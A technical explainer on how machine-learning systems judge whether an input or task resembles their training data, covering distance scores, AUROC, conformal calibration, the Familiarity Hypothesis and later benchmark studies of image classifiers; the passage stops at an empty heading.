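# Familiarity detection in machine learning: judging whether an input or a task resembles past training experience

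## What it means for an input or a task to be familiar

Familiarity detection measures how closely a new input or task resembles what a machine-learning system encountered in training. Such a system learns from examples, and its designers usually test it on more examples of the same kind, but in use it also encounters other kinds of inputs and tasks. Measuring resemblance lets the system act alone where it has relevant experience, and ask for help or raise an alarm where it has little. Much of the research goes by other names, such as anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection.

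Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, traces one version of familiarity detection to NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its neural network produced a steering angle from a camera image, and a second output tried to rebuild the image. Networks that compress and rebuild their inputs, called autoencoders, usually rebuild familiar inputs better, so a poor rebuild suggested that the steering angle should not be trusted.

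A system without such a check gives an answer even when the input is unfamiliar. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes an image classifier for monitoring the health of freshwater streams. Field workers net insects, a laboratory photographs them, and the classifier identifies each one; the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or broader groups), and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy. But the world has around 76,000 species of freshwater insect, some 1,200 of them in the United States, and the nets also collect leaves and trash. The classifier labels all of these as one of its 54 taxa. A simple estimate in 2011 put the equal error rate for detecting unfamiliar items at 20%. This means that, at the cut-off where both error rates are equal, the system would accept one in five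 unfamiliar items as known and reject the same share of known insects. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone dealt with this problem.

High confidence is no protection, and the last steps of a typical neural-network classifier explain why. A feature is an internal quantity of the network that responds to some pattern in the input, perhaps a striped leg. The whole vector of features for one image (1,024 numbers in Dietterich's illustration) is its embedding. For each class the network adds up the features with different weights, and the resulting raw score is that class's logit. The network then exponentiates the logits $\ell_k$ and divides by their total to get probabilities:

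$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

If three classes have logits of 8, 2 and 1, softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.7%. Logits of 3, −3 and −4 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that barely activates the features of any known class can therefore get as high a probability as a clear example of one. The size of the largest logit, which softmax discards, is itself a useful familiarity score. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes a radiologist who had the same complaint as a user: "The software will never say that it doesn’t know."

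### Resemblance, amount of experience and correctness

Someone who asks whether a system "knows" an input may be asking whether the input resembles past experience, how much similar experience there was, or whether the system will respond correctly.

A familiarity score increases as an input or task more closely resembles past experience. Many papers report the opposite, a strangeness or anomaly score, which can be converted to a familiarity score by changing its sign.

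An input can closely resemble a training example even when the training set contains few examples like it. Suppose the insect classifier's training set held a single photograph of a rare mayfly. A second photograph of that mayfly would match the first almost perfectly, and a score based only on the closest training example would be the same as if the training set had held ten thousand such photographs. Measuring the amount of relevant experience requires a count or, where no two inputs are identical, a pseudo-count, which is an estimate from a probability model of how often similar inputs have appeared before.

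Familiarity is separate from correctness. Dietterich's 2021 lectures list four threats to a competent classifier: ambiguous features, noisy labels, a region with little training data, and a class missing from the training data. The first two cause mistakes even on thoroughly familiar inputs.

In weather forecasting, by contrast, an AI model's answer may still be good when the conditions are new. A physics-based model calculates how the air will move, and its equations apply in the same way above a record temperature as below it. An AI model learns only from the weather of recent decades, so it might be expected to get a record-breaking heatwave wrong. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes an earlier global assessment that tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on later events that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979–2017. The assessment concluded that AI weather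 models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. *Beyond the record* challenges that as a general claim. So does *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), in which AI models that forecast a range of outcomes missed far fewer record heat events than the leading European physics-based ensemble.

However, the ranking at the highest temperatures depended partly on which reference data the comparison used. The paper finds only that any limits on extrapolation do not currently make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones; such limits may still exist. A record for one town may also be ordinary weather for another, in which case a model's global training data already includes something similar.

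Benchmarks show the same difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors. *probly* (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using a standard image network with ImageNet photos as the familiar data. A single network was clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar images than an ensemble, which is a group of networks whose disagreement is taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. The single network did not fall behind in this way on selective prediction, where a model may decline the cases it is least sure of. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) likewise found that entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, seemed better than variance for detecting unfamiliar data but not for detecting errors.

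There is also a theoretical argument for keeping them apart. Much of the field uses epistemic uncertainty (doubt about which model is correct, given limited data) as its signal of unfamiliarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that this uncertainty nearly disappears with enough familiar training data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In the paper's experiment, a detector built on this kind of uncertainty got worse as the training set grew, until it did about as well as a network with no uncertainty estimate. Epistemic uncertainty can still be a useful warning sign when data is scarce, but even a perfect estimate of it would not solve the detection problem.

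*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of systems that predict how nearby road users will move, notes that some work labels data points as outliers when the prediction error is large. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict large errors. This may be what an engineer wants, but it doesn't measure how closely an input resembles the training data.

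A driverless car's failure also doesn't show, by itself, whether the situation was unfamiliar to its software. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software on 105 driverless vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* describes the incident that led to the recall: on June 20 a vehicle entered the scene of a fire, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The software may have encountered smoke before, since Zoox says its update enhances an existing capability to detect it, and the head of the regulator wrote to the industry that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". It may have had too little experience of heavy smoke,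 or it may have had plenty and used it badly.

### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar tasks

An input is what a system receives, and a task is what it has to do with that input. Either can be new when the other is familiar. For example, if a classifier trained on pictures of 54 kinds of insect is shown a 55th kind, the input is new but the task of naming what is in the picture is familiar.

The reverse can also happen, when familiar objects call for an unfamiliar action. Waymo, another robotaxi company, recalled its software in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions a car that tried to drive past a rolling police road block on a highway. Hogan doesn't offer this reading, but the lanes, traffic and police cars were plausibly all familiar, and the unfamiliar part may have been having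 to stay behind vehicles that a car would normally overtake. A detector that compared only camera images with past camera images could have rated the scene as routine. To catch the difference, it would also have to compare goals and suitable actions.

### What counts as outside the training data

The training distribution is the source from which a system's training examples were drawn, including how likely each kind of example was to be drawn. For the insect classifier, it is something like "specimens of these 54 taxa, photographed this way, in these proportions". An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source.

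Researchers disagree about how different the other source has to be. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others also include changes of style, context or domain in classes the model already has. Dietterich separates the two by how researchers run their tests. In one kind of test, they train on one collection, such as handwritten digits, and then mix in a different collection, such as pictures of clothing. In the other, they split a single collection, training on the digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten. He considers the mixed-collection test usually easier, because collections differ in lighting, camera and general image statistics. He also considers it less realistic, because a postcode reader is unlikely to encounter pictures of clothing. New categories that look much like the old ones are a more common problem in practice.

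An anomaly is an input that differs markedly from most others, whether the cause is a new kind of thing, a broken sensor or a rare normal event. Dietterich uses the word more narrowly, for a data point generated by a different process. The wider sense is convenient because the causes often look identical until someone investigates. In that sense, an anomaly need not be OOD. A mayfly with a missing leg is an anomaly, but it may come from the same streams and nets as every other specimen.

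### Distance as a measure of strangeness

The most direct way to score resemblance is to look for the closest past example. If $D$ is the training set and $d$ a distance between two inputs, the nearest-neighbour strangeness of a new input $x$ is

$$A(x) = \min_{x_i \in D} d(x, x_i)$$

If familiarity is measured by the distance to the nearest training example, one mislabelled or unusual example can make every input near it look familiar. Averaging the distances to the nearest $k$ examples makes the measure less sensitive to such examples. The local outlier factor also divides by the distances between those neighbours and their own neighbours, so the same gap makes an input look less familiar in a dense region than in a sparse one.

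Simple methods of this sort do well when people choose the measurements by hand. Dietterich reports that his group built 11,888 test datasets from 19 public ones, varying how rare, hard to spot and tightly clustered the anomalies were, and how many irrelevant measurements the data included. Nearest neighbours and isolation forests were among the best of the leading methods. An isolation forest scores a point by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest.

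The result depends on how distance is measured, though. A measurement that appears twice in the data counts twice, and two correlated measurements together get too much weight. Distance also becomes less informative as the number of measurements grows. In three dimensions, the outermost tenth of a ball's radius holds 27% of its volume; in a hundred dimensions, it holds 99.997%. Points spread evenly through the hundred-dimensional ball therefore nearly all lie close to its surface, and the distances between pairs are so similar that a point's nearest neighbor is not much closer than the rest.

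The Mahalanobis distance deals with the correlations. It measures how far an input $x$ lies from the average $\mu$, adjusting for how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each measurement on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. (Some authors, Dietterich among them, print the formula without the square root. The ranking of inputs is the same.)

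Two thermometers on the same wall make the effect visible. Write each reading as a deviation from its average, in units that give each a variance of 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.95. For deviations $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$ the formula reduces to

$$d_M^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Readings of (2, 2) give (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975, or about 4.1. Readings of (2, −2) give (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975, which is 160. In both pairs, each reading is two standard deviations from its average, and the straight-line distance from the average is the same. But the gap between the instruments is 0 in the first pair and 4 in the second. With this correlation the gap has a variance of only 0.1, so a gap of 4 is more than twelve standard deviations wide. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about one pair in eight lies at least as far out as (2, 2) by this measure, while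 a pair like (2, −2) should essentially never occur.

The distance does not identify the cause, which could be a dead battery or a patch of sun on one thermometer. Using it also means assuming that familiar data forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Familiar images of ten different objects do not form one, so a common adaptation for classifiers is to compute an average embedding for each class and measure the distance from the input's embedding to the closest average.

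### From a score to an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when an input's strangeness score exceeds a threshold. Dietterich points out that holding false alarms, which are alarms on familiar inputs, to 5% requires only familiar data. The engineer scores familiar examples that were not used in training and sets the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it. Guaranteeing that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs is much harder, because that depends on how those inputs score, and nobody has a representative sample of everything unforeseen.

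AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic, which gives AUROC its name. That curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold.

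By this measure, the class-by-class Mahalanobis method looks good in one published test. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. Dietterich reports an AUROC of 0.939 for the Mahalanobis method and 0.899 for a score based on the classifier's own top probability. But with the error rate on one of the two groups held at 5%, the Mahalanobis method got only 54.5% of the other group right, and the probability score got 32.2%.

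Distance-based methods, which did well on hand-chosen measurements, failed in a harder test. A network learned 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, and the other 20 served as the unfamiliar classes. The local outlier factor, applied to the network's features, had an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance, while the largest logit had 0.72. Training had shaped the features to separate the known classes, and nothing in that process makes distances between embeddings meaningful for anything else.

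So an AUROC applies only to a particular detector tested on a particular set of unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general criticism that AUROC mixes the quality of the score with the kind of shift being tested, because new classes, new styles, and near and distant unfamiliar inputs all separate from familiar data differently.

It also ignores how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which can matter more than anything else in deployment. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only about 1.9% of its alarms are correct. For even half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep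 Learning* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve instead, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct and so falls as unfamiliar inputs become rarer.

The threshold is also harder to set when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Dietterich and colleagues proved in 2018 that an engineer can guarantee a detection rate without any labelled unfamiliar inputs, given a clean sample of familiar data and an unlabelled sample from the field in which a known fraction $\alpha$ is unfamiliar. The field sample mixes scores from both groups, so subtracting the familiar part leaves an estimate of the scores of unfamiliar inputs. The amount of data required grows with the square of $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$, so it increases about 11,000-fold when the unfamiliar fraction falls from one in ten to one in a thousand.

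Raw scores have no natural scale, and a distance of 12 means nothing until someone knows what normal inputs score. The conformal p-value supplies the scale. It takes $n$ normal examples that training did not use, called the calibration set, scores them all, and asks where the new input falls among them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as strange}}{n + 1}$$

Say nine calibration examples have strangeness scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1. A new input scores 2.2. Two calibration scores are at least as high, so $p = (2+1)/(9+1) = 3/10$. An input that scores 3.2 gets 1/10, and so does one that scores 3,200, because 1/10 is the smallest p-value possible with nine examples. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration examples, and 0.001 requires at least 999.

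The method is appealing because it works with any score and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This limit on false alarms holds on average over possible calibration sets, but the rate can be higher for a small, unlucky set. The method doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, and a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the input is familiar. A detector that raises an alarm at p-values of 0.05 or less still has the problem shown in the example with 5,090 alarms.

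The guarantee requires only that old and new normal data be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one doesn't change the probability of the whole sequence. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition. Thermometer readings from January and July violate it because temperatures change with the season, so a detector calibrated on January readings will flag an ordinary July afternoon as an anomaly until someone recalibrates it on summer readings.

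## An image classifier meets objects it was never taught

Hand-chosen measurements can make a new class easy to spot. If a detector had been trained on only two of the three species in a classic set of iris measurements, the third, setosa, would stand out because its petals are much shorter. An image classifier has no such hand-chosen measurements, so it has to detect new kinds of objects using features it learned for telling the old kinds apart. In this task, called open-set recognition, the classifier must name objects of the known classes and flag objects that belong to none of them.

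In 2021 Vaze and colleagues found that a well-trained ordinary classifier could match several detectors designed specially to recognize objects from new classes. They used the classifier's largest logit as a familiarity score and treated a low value as a sign of a new class. Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation in 2022, the Familiarity Hypothesis, which says this works mainly because a picture of a new object lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new. If so, the score should fall whenever something hides familiar features, and it should stay high when those features remain visible, even if the picture contains a new object.

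### Why the largest logit falls

If $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$, the logit for class $k$ is the weighted sum

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\, z_j$$

(Most networks also add a constant for each class.) The maximum-logit score is the largest $\ell_k$, and the older maximum-softmax score is the highest class probability.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, heron and truck, and four features, which respond to long necks, feathers, long beaks and wheels. Its weights for "heron" are 2, 1, 2 and −3. A clear photograph of a heron activates the features at 3, 2, 3 and 0, so the heron logit is 6 + 2 + 6 + 0 = 14. A photograph of a tapir might activate them at 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, since the snout looks slightly like a beak, and the heron logit is then 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. If the tapir's truck logit is −2, its largest logit is 3, and a threshold between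 3 and 14 would flag it. A threshold on the maximum softmax score would probably not flag the tapir, because a gap of 5 between the two logits gives "heron" a probability above 99%.

The "heron" logit falls for an image of a tapir because a heron's neck, feathers and beak are mostly missing, not because any feature in this network responds to tapirs. If the network detected novelty directly, the new object would activate features that count against the known classes, as a wheel counts against "heron", and those features would lower the logits.

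### Which features go missing

Dietterich and Guyer trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then showed it images from all ten. They first counted how many features each image activated above a threshold of 1. Images of the known classes activated about 10 on average, and images of the four new classes activated only 6. The gap appeared at every threshold except the very lowest. A plot of the embeddings showed that training had pulled the known classes outward into six clusters, while the new classes were mostly in the middle.

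A count like this doesn't show whether the missing activity concerns the object or its background. To find out, the researchers used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They kept 15 object classes, added training images of those classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained a classifier on eight of them, including dogs, boats and trains. The other seven, which included cats, cars and sofas, served as new classes. Then they made a copy of each picture with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged.

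If blurring the object changes a feature's activation, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. The average change for feature $j$ over the $N_k$ images labelled $k$ is

$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i} \left(z_{ij} - \tilde z_{ij}\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation in the original image $i$ and $\tilde z_{ij}$ the activation in the blurred copy. Above 0.02, Dietterich and Guyer call $j$ a presence feature, which is more active when the object is visible. Below −0.02 it is an absence feature, which is more active when the object has gone. They treat anything in between as neutral. Together with the sign of the feature's weight, this gives four types:

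| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Blurring lowers the activation** | Positive presence | Negative presence |
| **Blurring raises the activation** | Positive absence | Negative absence |

In the heron example, the long-neck feature is a positive presence feature. A feature that activated when feathers were missing and had a negative weight for "heron" would be a negative absence feature. Both lower the heron logit when the picture has no heron, so the Familiarity Hypothesis predicts that these two types account for most of the fall in the largest logit. If the network detected novelty directly, more of the fall should come from negative presence features.

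The logit is a sum in which feature $j$ contributes $w_{jk} z_j$, so its fall can be split by feature. Subtracting a feature's contribution in one image from its average contribution in images of class $k$ gives the loss due to that feature. For image 838, a picture of a new object, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.232 and negative absence features by 1.114. These two types, which represent missing familiar features, account for about 98% of the total loss, and positive presence features alone account for 83%. Positive absence features lowered the logit by only 0.050 and negative presence features by 0.130.

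Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit of all 857 new-class images, so a large fall was certain. The split between the feature types is more informative, and it held more widely. Positive presence features accounted for virtually all of the variation in the score across the 857 images. At the high end of the range, their effect reversed. Some new objects activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known object did, and the maximum logit could not be used to identify them as new.

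The method may count a feature that responds only to the object's outline as neutral, because blurring leaves the outline intact. The sign of a weight is also partly a matter of convention, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In this network, though, each feature's weights averaged almost zero across the classes, which makes it easier to interpret a negative weight as evidence against a class.

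### Three predictions and their tests in 2022

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. They expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit gives weight to the features that matter for its own class, while the usual Mahalanobis method applies one covariance matrix to every class. The AUROCs on five tests agreed with them:

| Known and new classes | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
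|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 new | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 easier new | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 harder new | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. It had beaten the probability score in the test with house numbers, but here the new classes came from the same collection as the known ones, or a closely related one. The maximum logit beat the maximum softmax by only 0.005 on CIFAR-10, while results varied by about 0.03 depending on which classes were held out.

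The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. The blurred PASCAL images were an extreme case. With clear pictures of known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new objects was 0.671, which is already poor. With blurred ones it fell to 0.540, so the classifier's score could hardly separate a blurred dog from a clear cat. This is a fairly weak test of the hypothesis, because a heavily blurred dog is unlike the training photographs, and a detector that worked on a different principle might flag it too.

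Dietterich and Guyer's third prediction, the most useful in practice, is that training a network on additional classes should help it detect new objects. The additional classes should produce more specific features, which should improve detection if it depends on missing features. They picked 10 known and 10 new classes from CIFAR-100 and used the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on only the 10 known classes and another on the known and auxiliary classes together, then computed both networks' scores from the 10 known logits alone. Auxiliary training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

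When the network learned more classes, some features became more specialised, while others became active on more of the images. Dietterich and Guyer called a feature active when it exceeded a cut-off set from its network's typical activations. In the network that learned 10 classes, each of the 384 features was active on at least a fifth of the known images. In the network that learned 90, five features were active on 2% of the images or fewer, and 20 were active on 70% or more.

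The experiment also doesn't isolate specificity as the cause. The second network was also trained on nine times as many classes and far more images, and a better classifier may detect new objects better for reasons other than specificity. Vaze and colleagues had already reported that detection improves with accuracy on the known classes. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) finds the same correlation across five video datasets, in systems that learn each action from a handful of clips.

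### How a familiarity score goes wrong

A car half hidden behind a hedge shows fewer of a car's features, so its logit falls and the detector may report a new kind of object. The detector can also miss a new kind of object that appears beside a familiar one. If a dog stands next to an animal the classifier has never seen, the dog's features keep the largest logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in a picture first and scoring each one separately. That would help only if the program that finds the objects also finds kinds it was not trained on.

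Someone can also alter the picture on purpose. Standard attack methods calculate tiny pixel changes that raise or lower a chosen logit, and Dietterich and Guyer predicted that it would be very easy to raise a single logit enough to hide a new object. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, later studied attacks that make new objects look familiar and attacks that make familiar objects look new.

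### New classes that resemble the old ones

The seven new PASCAL classes included cats, which share fur, ears and four legs with the dogs in the training set. If a classifier detects new objects by the absence of familiar features, an object that has most of those features should be very hard to detect. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, using photographs of animals, plants and fungi. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They then grouped the new species by how many steps up the biological family tree one must go to reach a group that also contains a training species. A new species in a familiar genus is one step away, while an oak is seven steps away for a bird classifier.

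New species from familiar genera were the hardest to detect. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, and detection generally improved as the new species became more distant from the training species. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the network confidently gives a new species the name of a close relative. Dietterich's stream-insect classifier is vulnerable to the same error, since many of the species missing from its 54 taxa are presumably close relatives of the ones it learned.

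Performance dropped again at the greatest distance, where the new classes were plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants looked familiar because they had appeared in the backgrounds of training photographs, such as those of birds and insects. The maximum logit cannot separate an object's features from those of its surroundings.

The best score also depended on how much the new classes differed from the training classes. For new bird species from familiar genera, using groups of five networks, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.701, disagreement between the networks 0.670, and distance to the nearest training image 0.641. For the most distant classes, disagreement did better than the maximum logit. Someone who compares methods only on distant classes can therefore choose the wrong one for a museum or a field survey, where the next unknown species probably looks a lot like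 a known one.

Networks trained to recognise individual species were better at detecting new genera and families than networks trained only on the broader groups, which fits Dietterich and Guyer's result with auxiliary classes. Lang and colleagues also tried penalising features that reveal an animal's genus, family or order, so that the network would rely more on features specific to each species. This raised the AUROC for the closest new birds from 0.680 to 0.699 but made detection of more distant classes worse.

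### The hypothesis on larger networks

The 2022 experiments used networks that were small even then, and the prediction about the Mahalanobis distance has not held up on newer ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found why the method works well on some networks and fails on others. The method assumes that the embeddings of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that these clouds all have the same shape. With about a thousand features, embeddings from such a cloud would all have nearly the same length. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and the method rated images with short embeddings as familiar whether or not they were. Plain black images activate a network very little, so their embeddings are short and the method often wrongly rates them as familiar too.

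They fix this by dividing each embedding by its length before computing any averages or distances, which improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. The same fault may explain some of the Mahalanobis method's poor results in 2022, since new objects in those experiments also tended to produce short embeddings. By 2026 the ranking had largely reversed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on each of eight ImageNet classifiers, and some version of the corrected Mahalanobis distance was best on six of them, though its lead over the next-best score was small.

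Müller and Hein's results also suggest that a more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. They measured the share of new-class images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, called the miss rate here. With the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2's miss rate was 58.2% on NINCO, a collection whose makers checked it for stray ImageNet classes. A less accurate network, trained with a different recipe, had a rate of 31.3%.

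Another part of the original evidence depends on the network. Dietterich and Guyer cited several studies in which new objects produced shorter embeddings than known ones, as expected if new objects activate fewer features. Müller and Hein dispute that this holds in general. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the conflicting reports, including one detector built on the opposite assumption, and found no consistent pattern. The count of 10 active features against 6 is therefore best read as describing only one small network.

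Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the Familiarity Hypothesis as an account of what logits measure, but they dispute that a detector can only measure familiarity. Dietterich and Guyer thought this limitation was probably inherent in training without the new classes. They compared it with a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes were later almost blind to the other kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the limitation to the classifier's weights instead. For any one class, many weights are close to zero, so the features they multiply hardly affect that class's logit. A new object can therefore activate those features in unusual ways without changing the score much.

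Their method, COSTARR, uses this discarded information. It takes the class with the largest logit and compares the image with that class's average training image twice, once by the raw features and once by the weighted features. It then multiplies the combined similarity by a rescaled version of the logit. In one ImageNet class, the average logits were close, at 8.959 for known images and 8.143 for new ones, while the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. The comparison used new images that the classifier had been most confident about, which partly explains the small gap between the logits.

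Across five networks, the method beat the maximum logit, the maximum softmax and three other detectors. On NINCO, with the large network Hiera-H, it scored 0.812, against 0.760 for the maximum softmax and 0.706 for the maximum logit. Under this measure, unlike AUROC, a known image counts as a success only if the system both accepts it and names it correctly. That may be why the maximum softmax beat the maximum logit in nearly every comparison, the reverse of the 2022 result.

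Tests of COSTARR's separate parts support the theory less than its overall results do. On Hiera-H, similarity to the class average scored 0.809 with raw features alone and 0.807 with weighted features alone. Almost all the gain over the maximum logit therefore came from comparing the whole pattern of features with the class average, and recovering the information lost in weighting added very little. On an older network, ResNet-50, the raw features mattered far more. COSTARR's score still measures familiarity, since it compares an image with known classes, but unlike the maximum logit, it can fall because of unexpected activity as well as missing activity.

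### Networks that have seen far more than the known classes

Large vision models now commonly train on many millions of images, often without class labels, before being fitted to a particular set of classes. Auxiliary training with 80 extra classes was a small version of this practice. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several such models as detectors without further training. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, did better than earlier detection methods, while CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, failed on some tasks with closely related classes. Further training on the ImageNet classes made DINOv2's detection worse on three of four test collections. Learning to separate the known classes may have weakened features useful for recognizing objects outside those classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations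 Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests the successor, DINOv3, at several sizes and without class labels for the familiar images.

In these experiments, "new" means only that an object is missing from the classifier's list of classes. A model trained on a huge collection of web images may well have seen that object many times. Lang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks from scratch, so their low figures for closely related species come from networks that had not seen those species.

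Even with this advantage, large models do badly when new objects closely resemble the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected images of such objects from ImageNet itself. Earlier annotators had rechecked its 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 class names. The researchers examined these and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish originally labelled as an electric ray. More than half show close relatives of their original ImageNet class.

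Their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, missed far more new objects when they were close to the classes it had been taught. With the best of the 21 scores for each collection, its miss rate was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the 655 mislabelled images. The lowest miss rate on the mislabelled images, across all eight classifiers and every score, was 64.4%, from a version of DINOv3 with 6.7 billion parameters. These images had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are harder than a typical sample of near novelty. EVA02-L's best AUROC on them was 0.842, which looks respectable even though the detector lets through about two in three of these new objects at the usual threshold.

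Models that match images with text allow a different kind of detector, which compares the picture with the names of the known classes and a list of other names. It flags the picture if too much of the similarity is to names on the second list. With one such model, SigLIP 2, the detector had a miss rate of 71.8% when it used only the known names. The rate fell to 51.3% when a language model supplied about 19,600 names of close relatives, and to 6.0% when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the new objects.

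Nobody could deploy that last version, because it requires knowing in advance which new objects will appear. But it detects a new object by what is present in the picture, which the maximum logit mostly fails to do, according to the Familiarity Hypothesis. These models evidently have features that distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray, but the detector usually lacks the new object's name to compare those features with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* applies a related oracle test to the features of ordinary classifiers.

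## Testing whether a classifier's features can reveal unfamiliar images

A detector that works from a classifier's embeddings can only use the information they contain. If photographs of dogs and cats produce the same embeddings, the detector cannot tell the dogs from the cats. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training makes such overlaps likely, and that it is a mistake to rely on a classifier trained only on familiar images to detect unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is the extended version of that paper.

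They object that the usual scores don't directly measure what a detector's user wants to know, which is whether an image came from outside the training distribution. The distance between embeddings measures how unusual the image's features are, and the highest softmax probability measures the network's confidence in its choice among the known labels. These scores work at all because images from elsewhere often have unusual features or uncertain labels, but they need not have either. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like, so if a dog shares a few features with trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence.

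Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated these from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the embeddings, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals, so the features it used to tell cats from trucks were presumably present in dogs too. The Familiarity Hypothesis predicts the same failure, because a dog has most of the features this network associates with cats.

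### The oracle test

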